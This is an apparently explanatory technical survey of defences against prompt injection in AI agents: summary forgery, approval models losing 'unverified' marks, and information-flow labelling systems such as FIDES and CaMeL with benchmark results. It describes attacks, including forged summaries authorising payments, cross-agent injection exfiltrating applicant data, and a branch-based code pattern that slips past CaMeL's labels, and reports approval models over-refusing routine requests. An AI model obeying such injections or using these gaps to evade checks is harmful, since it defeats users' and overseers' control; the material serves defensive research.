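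Their fix lets the agent continue from the summary but gives the software that permits or blocks its actions the user's messages word for word, with cryptographic tags that reveal any change. In 40 attacked test episodes, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was working from the summary. The method still can't verify a value that the agent has to get from a document because the user didn't state it, such as the account number in "pay this invoice", unless something authenticates the document's source.

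On 15 October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, so that the component that reviews the agent's actions now attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested the change by rewriting saved summaries to claim that the user had requested a payment to the attacker. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none. A summary can also contain a false authorisation when there is no attacker. In August 2026, a Codex user reported that a summary had turned the assistant's own plan into an authorisation from the user.

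### Losing the word "unverified"

Flattening happens in code, before the summariser reads anything, and it removes the record of origin the same way every time, so a programmer can find the fault and fix it. A model can also lose the record while rewriting text that clearly identified its source, in which case there is no faulty line of code to fix.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied this second failure in systems where one model proposes an action and another approves or refuses it. The approving model often sees only a summary. If the original message said that an action was authorised but that nobody had verified this, the summary may keep the authorisation and drop the caveat, even when no attacker is involved.

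The main experiment used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as paying a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Hu showed each action to 11 approving models with four versions of the accompanying note. One version made no claim about authorisation. Another attributed the claim to the planning agent and marked it unverified. The third stated simply that the action was authorised, and the fourth marked the claim as verified. These are the approval rates for six of the models:

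| Approving model | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Hu's main measure is the rise in approval when the mark disappears, $\Delta_{\text{status}} = p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{visible}}$. For Qwen2.5-14B it is 88.6 percentage points. Much of that rise comes from losing a warning, because this model approved 75.1% of the actions with no claim present. A second measure, $\Delta_{\text{claim}} = p_{\text{lost}} - p_{\text{none}}$, gives the effect of adding the unsupported claim, which was 22.4 points for the same model and 35.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without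 the mark, most of the models treated the claim almost exactly like a verified one.

Keeping the "unverified" mark does not always help. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything once the note mentioned authorisation, even with the mark visible.

Removing the mark also removed the attribution to the planning agent, so Hu tested the wording separately. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was marked only as reported by the requester, compared with 16% when it was marked "unverified". For this model, naming a source was therefore less effective than saying that the claim was unchecked.

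### How often ordinary rewriting loses the mark

Hu had two stronger models judge whether 60 summaries and 250 notes from memory compressors, which are models that shorten information for storage, still conveyed that a claim was unverified. The judges labelled 10% to 13% of the summaries as having lost this information entirely, or 17% including those that had only weakened it. The memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90% of their notes.

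Four models did both jobs:

| Model | Lost in summaries | Lost in memory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% |

Llama-3.1-8B kept the doubt in every summary but lost it in nearly every memory note. Testing a model on one kind of rewriting therefore doesn't show that it will preserve the same information in another. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

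Hu then connected the parts. Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised the marked claim, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for storage, and a third model decided whether to approve the action. The test also included 16 routine requests that the approving model should have accepted:

| Approving model | Risky actions approved, mark intact | Risky actions approved, after rewriting | Routine requests refused, mark intact | Routine requests refused, after rewriting |
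|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the mark intact, the approving models stopped nearly all the risky actions but also refused many of the routine ones, and Qwen2.5-14B refused every request. After rewriting, the models accepted all the routine requests and most of the risky ones. The mark made them more cautious in general but did not help them tell risky requests from routine ones, so a company that preserved it perfectly might still find the system unusable.

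A better summariser helped only a little. With Llama-3.1-8B as the summariser, words expressing the doubt survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet the two approving models in this test still accepted 48% and 43% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation in the main clause and added at the end that verification was not available. Adding a standard "unverified" tag to the end of notes that had lost the mark also helped only partly. On the 15 affected notes for each model, the tag lowered approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, to between 41% and 69%.

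Summarising can remove other kinds of information too. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested 49 combinations of memory system and language model. In 48 of them, the stored memory kept a claim but lost its source's limits on how the agent could use it. Compaction can also delete genuine safety rules. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases compaction so that it deletes a legitimate constraint, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. A clerk's instruction never to change a supplier's bank details without a telephone call could be lost this way.

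### Why instructing the approving model is unreliable

Hu tested on six models whether telling the approving model to accept only verified authorisation would make it refuse a bare claim even after the word "unverified" had disappeared. The instruction removed the effect of losing that word for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but made the effect larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to refuse routine requests, even when the note described their authorisation as verified.

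The instruction also relies on the word "verified" being true. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents almost never acted on a stored claim described as recorded but never verified. They accepted other claims at similar rates, whether the claim had no source, a named source or a forged authoritative source. An attacker who can write to the memory can leave out the note that a claim is unverified, or falsely add that it was verified.

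Putting the unverified status in a structured format doesn't reliably preserve it if a model still rewrites the text. Hu put the status in a JSON field and passed it through a summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% when the same status appeared in prose. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in only 10% of cases in JSON, but in all cases in prose.

Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to it as separate data that the approving model would read directly, but did not build such a system. The program also has to create that data itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a security check trusted statements of origin inside tool results. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the program matched each result to the tool call that produced it.

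## Carrying trust labels from source to action

A program can track where a value came from even after a model has rewritten the text around it, if the program stores that record where no model can edit it. Information-flow control, which computer security researchers have studied since the 1970s, does this with labels. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, computes a label for everything derived from it, and checks the labels before allowing a sensitive action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted the method to AI agents in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

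### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

The trust labels introduced earlier are called integrity labels in this field. A confidentiality label records who may see a value. The simplest scheme labels data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and as public ($L$, for low confidentiality) or secret ($H$, for high).

When software combines two pieces of data, it also has to combine their labels. Costa and colleagues arrange the labels in a lattice, a set with an ordering $\sqsubseteq$ in which $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that $b$ is at least as restrictive as $a$. Any two labels have a join, written $a \sqcup b$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Since $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $L \sqsubseteq H$,

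$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad L \sqcup H = H.$$

A sentence based on a trusted record and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and a summary of a public page and a secret file is secret. Some papers order integrity in the opposite direction and take a "meet" instead of a join, which gives the same answer. One example is *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents from outside.

Two levels are often too coarse. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of people who may read a value, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text based on both. An integrity label can be the set of people who might have written a value, and the join is the union, since anyone who could alter either source could have affected the result. A full label pairs the two kinds, and software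 joins each part separately.

### Labelling the invoice by hand

Suppose an outsider emails an invoice to the clerk and copies in the finance manager. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and by default they treat the user's request as trusted and public. If the clerk, the manager and an auditor may read the supplier register, the labels are as follows:

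| Value | Derived from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | | $T$ | everyone |
| Invoice email | | $U$ | sender, clerk, manager |
| Supplier register | | $T$ | clerk, manager, auditor |
| Handoff with five fields | request, email | $U$ | sender, clerk, manager |
| Register entry found with `vendor_id` | register, handoff | $U$ | clerk, manager |

All five fields of the handoff are untrusted because the quarantined model read the email to produce them.

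The last row is less obvious because the account number in that entry came from the company's own records. But the email determined which entry the software looked up, so an attacker could get the wrong supplier paid, though not invent an account. Costa and colleagues' rule therefore gives a tool's result the labels of its arguments as well as those of the data it read. The entry's permitted readers also exclude the sender, so the agent can't quote the account number in a payment confirmation to the sender, even though a genuine supplier already knows it.

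The company has to endorse the account number before it can make the payment. *Trident* (2026), an agent design that uses a similar case as its running example, does this with a rule that an administrator writes in advance. The rule lets the agent make one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a vendor record on file, so the email can only determine which of those vendors is paid. The rule needs a cap because no trusted record contains the amount due.

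### One untrusted message taints the rest

Tracking labels in this way while an agent runs is called taint tracking. Costa and colleagues first add it to an ordinary agent loop. The clerk's request enters the conversation with the label $T$, and the model asks to read the inbox. The software checks that call against the policy, runs it, and labels the result $U$. At the next model query, it joins the labels of all the messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ in the conversation and gives the result to the model's response:

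$$\ell_{\text{response}} = \ell(m_1) \sqcup \ell(m_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n).$$

If even one of the messages is an untrusted email, the label is $U$. If the model then proposes a payment, the call and all its arguments are untrusted, and a policy that allows only trusted payments blocks the call.

The join combines the trust labels of every message in the conversation because the software can't tell which messages influenced the response. *Kairos* describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem.

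Once a conversation is labelled untrusted, it stays untrusted. If the clerk decides that the invoice is fake and asks the agent to make a different payment, the new payment is still untrusted even if the clerk types in the correct account number, because the fake invoice is still in the conversation. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved in *APPA* that when a call fails a check of this kind, nothing the agent reads afterwards can make it pass.

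This problem is called label creep, and *Trident* explains why it is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. A program that branches on untrusted data eventually leaves the branch, and its later steps no longer depend on that data. An agent chooses each step based on everything it has read so far, so once it reads untrusted data, all its later steps depend on that data.

Taint tracking keeps untrusted text from becoming trusted when a model summarizes it. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity, whatever the quarantined model writes. If a coding agent labelled its compacted conversations by this rule, a forged approval would remain untrusted even when the summary attributed it to the user, but the user's real instructions in the same summary would become untrusted too.

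### Hiding untrusted values in FIDES

FIDES avoids much of this taint by hiding untrusted values before the privileged model reads them. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the conversation's current label. It leaves a part visible if adding it would not make the conversation's label more restrictive. Otherwise, it stores the part and its label in an opaque variable. For an email, the model might see the date and an authenticated sender address, but only variable names for the subject and body.

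As in Willison's pattern, the model can pass a variable on or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of everything used to produce it. FIDES can also record the answer's type, so that a policy can set looser rules for a yes-or-no answer than for a sentence. If the model needs a variable's content, it can expand the variable, which puts the content into the conversation and taints everything that follows.

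Variables keep their labels when the software substitutes their values into a call. The decision to make a call can therefore have a different label from the call's arguments. A model that has seen only the clerk's request and some variable names can propose

$$\texttt{pay}^{T}(\texttt{account}^{U}, \texttt{amount}^{U}),$$

a trusted decision to pay with untrusted details.

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. For consequential actions, such as payments, the decision to act and all the arguments must be trusted. For tools that send data, every recipient must be a permitted reader. The second policy limits what a message can leak, though an injection can still trigger one.

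The policy for consequential actions would block the payment above. However, the version that Costa and colleagues tested checked only the label of the decision for payments and ignored the labels of the arguments. An attacker who put a false account number in an invoice could still have been paid if the agent passed the number in a variable.

### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and its 36 injection tasks are goals an attacker might have. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment and placed the injection in data the agent would read. AgentDojo's code then checked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and whether it had achieved the attacker's.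 They ran the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and measured performance on ordinary tasks with both GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model.

Without policy checks, a basic agent carried out 152 real injections. FIDES still carried out 21, because nothing stopped the model from expanding a variable and obeying its contents. Policy checks reduced both counts to zero. The benefit of hiding values is that the agent can complete more tasks while the checks are on.

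AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, labelling a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections targeted it. This makes the zero result much less surprising, because they had marked in advance every place where an attack would appear. The test is good evidence that FIDES enforces its policies when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often an administrator would label fields correctly.

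The counts of real injections also leave out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful. In some, the policy had already blocked the attacker's call. In others, the injection only changed the wording of the agent's reply, for example by making it recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES doesn't prevent that kind of attack, but it keeps the untrusted label on the text. Someone who relies on the agent's summaries would still be misled unless the software displayed the label.

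The percentages of user tasks completed with no attack present show what the checks cost:

| Model | Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
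| o1 | Basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1 | Basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1 | FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| o1 | FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. Travel was the exception because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the basic agent lost little there, while FIDES still had to work with variables.

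Banking tasks remained difficult for both because many require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to block. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right actions depend on the content of the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

Hiding data can also make a model guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted and visible, but the transaction's description was hidden in a variable. The model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, since every value the model had read was trusted, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

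### Planning around the labels

These figures may overstate how much labels hinder agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents ask a person to approve each consequential action. A benchmark lets an undefended agent act as if somebody had approved everything, then compares it with a defended agent that gets no approvals. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, instead count the approvals an agent needs.

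Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES that also tells the model about the labels and policies. The model has to explain its plan before it expands a variable, which discourages needless expansion. It can also ask the user to endorse a variable's content, which changes the label to trusted and leaves the conversation untainted. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

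Their AgentDojo results with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.3% of tasks without approvals and Prudentia completed 42.5%, so Prudentia's planning around policies seems to need a stronger model. Prudentia also cost more, averaging about 3.9 US cents per banking task on GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels alone.

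Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without human participants and assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Endorsement depends more on that assumption than approval does. A user who wrongly approves a payment allows one bad payment, but a user who endorses an email without noticing an injection lets the injection influence every later action in the conversation.

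APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets the agent read untrusted data in a temporary branch of the conversation. The taint stays in the branch, and only a value from a fixed set of options returns to the main conversation. They observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs, in which the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks. They acknowledge that a hijacked branch can still return a false value from the permitted options.

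### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, settles the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it addresses a weakness of his own dual-model pattern. In that pattern, an injection can't change the plan but can still change a value, such as the address the agent sends a document to.

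In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables came from which others. Each value has tags, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as recording its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although unlike Hardy's capabilities they don't themselves grant authority. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags.

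Willison gives the example of a program that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find a colleague's address in it, and sends the colleague a reminder. The address is untrusted because it came from the email. If it matches an address already trusted under the user's policies, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, the interpreter can prompt the user.

For the invoice, the program could extract the five fields, look up the vendor and pay, with a policy that accepts account numbers only from the register. The attacker can't add a step to this program but can still steer which branch it takes. If the program pays small invoices automatically and refers large ones to the clerk, the attacker can send several small ones.

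The main drawback of a fixed plan is that the agent can't respond to what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this approach has no solution when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take, as in a request to deal with whatever a caterer's email asks for. FIDES can attempt such a task by expanding the email, but its checks may then block the actions the email calls for. *Trident*, which was designed for these requests, completed between 54% and 74% of the tasks in its own benchmark while under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more tasks than CaMeL or FIDES.

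### When a summary crosses between agents

CaMeL's tags protect a value only while it stays inside one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no extra policies. The user asked only for a summary of a list of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An orchestrator asked a database agent for the list, had its quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary in a message to a notification agent.

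The researchers planted an injection in the database. It didn't change the database agent's or the orchestrator's plans, because their privileged models never read it. But the notification agent treated the orchestrator's message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injection as part of that request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. CaMeL had worked as designed in all three agents, but the untrusted label was lost when the summary became part of an instruction.

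The fix divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model can read, and a set of opaque variables. The interpreter prevents the instruction from depending on any tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they move to the next agent.

They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and zero with the fix. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents crossed between agents as described above. The 0.2% is probably a poor guide to the size of the gap. GPT-5.5 resisted all the benchmark's attacks even without CaMeL, and the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

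The loss in task completion from using CaMeL has shrunk as models have improved. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a multi-agent benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. The fix lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process that output before seeing any of it.

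### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses a similar split between a trusted and an untrusted part. The trusted part has the tools and receives untrusted data only as numbered references. The untrusted part reads the raw text and has no tools by default, but a developer can give it harmless ones such as web search.

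Software raises an alert when the trusted part uses a reference in its final answer to the user or in an action that the untrusted part could not perform itself, such as a payment. It also raises an alert when the trusted part requests to read untrusted text as instructions. The alert shows the raw value, its source and what the agent is about to do with it, and the user decides whether to continue.

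In the invoice system, an account number taken from the email would trigger an alert before payment, whereas the policy in the FIDES test would have let it through. But the clerk would still have to recognize that the number was wrong, and an alert showing a plausible number and a familiar supplier's name may not help much unless the clerk checks the register.

Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity on a modified version of AgentDojo in which attackers could use false information and phishing links as well as instructions. With GPT-4o, at least one attack succeeded on 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent and on none against Prompt Flow Integrity. They counted an attack as failed whenever the software raised an alert, because the user might then refuse the action. The result therefore shows that the software never missed an unsafe use of untrusted data in these tests, but not how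 often users would respond correctly to the alerts.

The system raised 144 alerts over the 97 tasks, about 1.5 per task, compared with 399 for an agent that asked before every tool call. It completed 62% of the tasks without a successful attack, while the ordinary agent did so on 12%, but it used about 91% more tokens and took 63% longer. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent had completed and traced about three-quarters of the failures to the trusted part misusing references or sending poor queries to the untrusted part.

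### Who assigns the first label

All these systems calculate labels from other labels, so a person or a program has to supply the first ones. In *Kairos* and *Trident*, the policy's author does this in advance. *Trident* treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator has declared otherwise, and this can't change during a task. Prompt Flow Integrity also starts with everything untrusted, but tool developers can mark their outputs as trusted, and users can choose to trust a source once, always or never. If a tired user responds to an alert by picking "always", the source stays trusted in every later task.

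If a source is wrongly marked as trusted, everything derived from it is trusted too, and no later check will catch the error. Suppose the company trusts its supplier register because it is an internal database, but suppliers can edit their own bank details through a website. An attacker with one supplier's password can then put a false account number into a trusted record, and the payment will pass even the strictest policy without alerting the clerk.

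Wrongly marking a source as untrusted is easier to notice, because the agent stops working. In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted a password reset link from a recent email. FIDES could not pick the right link because it had no way to tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Repeated failures like this also pressure the company to loosen its rules.

More detailed labels would help, but *Causality Laundering* (2026) notes that labels on individual fields are useful only if the developer sets them individually. If every field inherits the label of the whole record, the extra detail makes no difference. For emails, a mail server can often verify the sender's address, so a developer could mark that field as trusted and leave the body untrusted. But as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues, verifying where something came from does not make it safe or correct. For example, an attacker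 may control a genuine supplier's email account.

Each tool could also supply labels with its data. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A company can probably rely on labels from its own tools, but it would need some reason, perhaps certification, to trust labels from tools in an open marketplace.

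Costa and colleagues mention that a system might also upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. Adaptive attacks usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, so a detector's clearance would be a poor basis for allowing a payment.

Most companies will also have tools that nobody has labelled yet. Kravchenko and colleagues give data from such tools an "unknown" label instead of guessing. The agent can keep using the data until it reaches an action that depends on the missing label. The software then searches, within a preset limit, for an approved way to determine the label, and blocks the action if it can't find one.

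## Where label tracking leaks and what has been proved

Software can lose a label while the agent runs, even if every source starts with the right one. In an explicit flow, a program copies a value or computes a new one from it, as when a summary repeats an account number. In an implicit flow, a value decides what the program does next. For example, a program might email "yes" if a customer's balance is above $10,000 and "no" otherwise. The recipient then learns whether the balance is above $10,000, even though neither word contains the balance.

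Joining labels covers explicit flows if every operation does it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter fails to do it when inserting an untrusted value into quoted text, so the value becomes trusted. Programmers can fix such an omission. Implicit flows need an extra label, the program-counter label, which joins the labels of all the conditions that led the program to its current line. Everything the program does on that line gets at least this label. CaMeL can therefore block an email sent directly from a branch that depends on a secret balance.

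### The branch not taken

Two extra variables are enough to get around that check:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

Only `balance` is secret at the start. The table follows the other two variables in both cases:

| Step | Balance above $10,000 | Balance of $10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| First two lines | `rich` and `tmp` are true and public | `rich` and `tmp` are true and public |
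| `if balance > 10000` | branch runs; `tmp` becomes false and secret | branch skipped; `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp` | branch skipped; `rich` stays true and public | branch runs; `rich` becomes false and public |
| `if rich` | email sent | nothing sent |

CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed `rich`, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value reveals the secret. The last condition reads only a public variable, so the email is sent. Garby and colleagues trace this technique to a 1974 paper by Fenton.

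An attacker can't insert these lines into CaMeL's fixed plan. But a plan could contain the same pattern by accident, and label tracking is supposed to be safe for any plan.

The same fault affects integrity. If the first condition tests an untrusted email, the last variable keeps its trusted label even though the email's sender chose the variable's value. In the invoice system, that variable might record whether to hold a payment for review. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-agent version of CaMeL has this fault because it extends the same interpreter. Their security argument assumes that the interpreter catches all such dependencies, so the design is sound but the current code may not enforce it.

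A rule called no-high-upgrade closes the gap by stopping the program whenever a secret condition would make it change a public variable. Here the program would stop at `tmp = False`, and no email would go out in either case.

### From one bit to the whole secret

Stopping the program still leaks information. It stops only when the balance is above $10,000, so anyone who can tell whether it finished learns this. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of one bit per run, but the leak becomes serious if an attacker can repeat the run with different questions.

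CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary Python loop that retries when a program fails. The loop doesn't track labels, so each attempt starts without labels from the last one, even though the new program depends on the previous error. If the policy blocks an attempt only when the balance is above a threshold, the next attempt can use a threshold chosen from the result. Halving the range each time would identify a whole-dollar balance of up to about $1 million in 20 attempts.

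CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring gives no formal guarantee. They argue from the design of the loop and do not report a measured attack.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

These leaks violate noninterference. A system has this property if changing inputs an observer isn't allowed to see never changes what the observer sees. For confidentiality, this means that secrets never affect public outputs. For integrity, it means that untrusted inputs never affect trusted outputs, so no email could influence an account number labelled as trusted.

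Write $x_1 \sim_n x_2$ when two inputs look the same to an observer who sees only values with labels at or below $n$. A program $P$ that always finishes and uses no randomness has noninterference if, for every $n$,

$$x_1 \sim_n x_2 \implies P(x_1) \sim_n P(x_2).$$

The balance program fails this test. Two inputs that differ only in the secret balance produce different public results, since one run sends an email and the other doesn't.

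Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for FIDES. An agent chooses its tool calls based on what it has read, so the property would in practice ban any tool with public effects once the agent had read a secret. They proved a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Each path that an agent can take has a combined effect on the stored data, which they write as a function $g$. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every path,

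$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that two sets of stored data have the same public parts. The condition compares the effect of one path on different secrets, but it ignores what an observer can learn from which path the agent took. A program that emails "yes" on one path and "no" on another satisfies it, because each path sends the same word whatever the balance is. Timing and the size of network packets are outside the model too, and the proof treats the language model as deterministic, although deployed models usually sample their replies at random.

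A single yes-or-no decision reveals little, but Garby and colleagues warn that leaks through control flow can be efficient in systems that treat code as data. For instance, a generated program could transmit a whole account number without copying it, by going through the digits one at a time and fetching a different public page for each value.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for a whole programming language instead of one agent design. Their language, LLMbda, extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs are built from functions. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. The conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent to the model, and the model's reply gets that label. If the program runs the reply as code, the label becomes the program-counter label, so code written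 by a model that has read a hostile email can't produce a trusted value on its own.

Two commands control what the model can see. `fork` runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps the result. `clear` empties the conversation. Sending a prompt from a forked and cleared conversation reproduces Willison's quarantined model in a few lines of code. The theorem also covers agents that separate trusted and untrusted text in other ways.

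The interpreter applies the no-high-upgrade rule to conversations. In one example, a program tells the model that `x` is false, then tells it that `x` is true only if a secret condition holds, and then asks for `x`. The interpreter stops the program at the second message because the content of a public conversation would otherwise depend on the secret.

Since the model's replies are random, the theorem compares probability distributions. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer, and let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of what that observer sees from each. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or end when a policy check stops them. The theorem guarantees a single distribution $\omega$, also with a total of at most 1, such that for every outcome $q$

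$$\mu(q) \leq \omega(q) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu(q) \leq \omega(q).$$

In other words, $\mu$ and $\nu$ could become identical if more runs finished. For programs that always finish, they are already identical.

The theorem is "termination-insensitive" because it lets a secret affect whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues also bound the resulting difference between the distributions:

$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \leq \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

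Here $\Delta$ is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes, and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability of not finishing. If a program always finishes when given one secret but fails to finish 10% of the time when given another, $\Delta$ is at most 0.05. A retry loop written in LLMbda carries labels like any other code, so it can't gradually leak a secret through repeated failures. An operator who automatically restarted failed programs from outside LLMbda would reintroduce that leak.

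Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that calls the language model. However, their model of the agent places all data sources inside the program, whereas real tools exchange data with outside services.

### Endorsement and its limits

Some tasks are impossible unless a program can decide to trust a value from an untrusted source. LLMbda has an explicit command for this, `endorse`, which a reviewer can find in the code. Suppose a value's label has an integrity part $i$ and a confidentiality part $s$, and the program endorses the value to a new integrity level $t$. If the program-counter label is $p$, the result has the label

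$$p \sqcup \langle t, s \rangle.$$

The confidentiality part stays at least as strict as before, so endorsement can't make a secret public. Because of the join with $p$, endorsement has no effect in code running as untrusted. An attacker who gets a model to write code containing `endorse` therefore gains nothing, as long as the code keeps its untrusted label.

A second theorem guarantees that secrets stay protected whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. Integrity has no such guarantee, because the purpose of endorsing data is to remove its untrusted label. If a program endorses an account number from an attacker's email, it then treats that number as trusted.

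Endorsements can also build on one another. If a program endorses hostile text and then runs code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking each endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again. They also describe a version that accepts only values from a fixed list of $n$ options, which would let an attacker pass at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or three bits for a list of eight categories. They have not yet proved formal guarantees for either restriction.

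### The banking test

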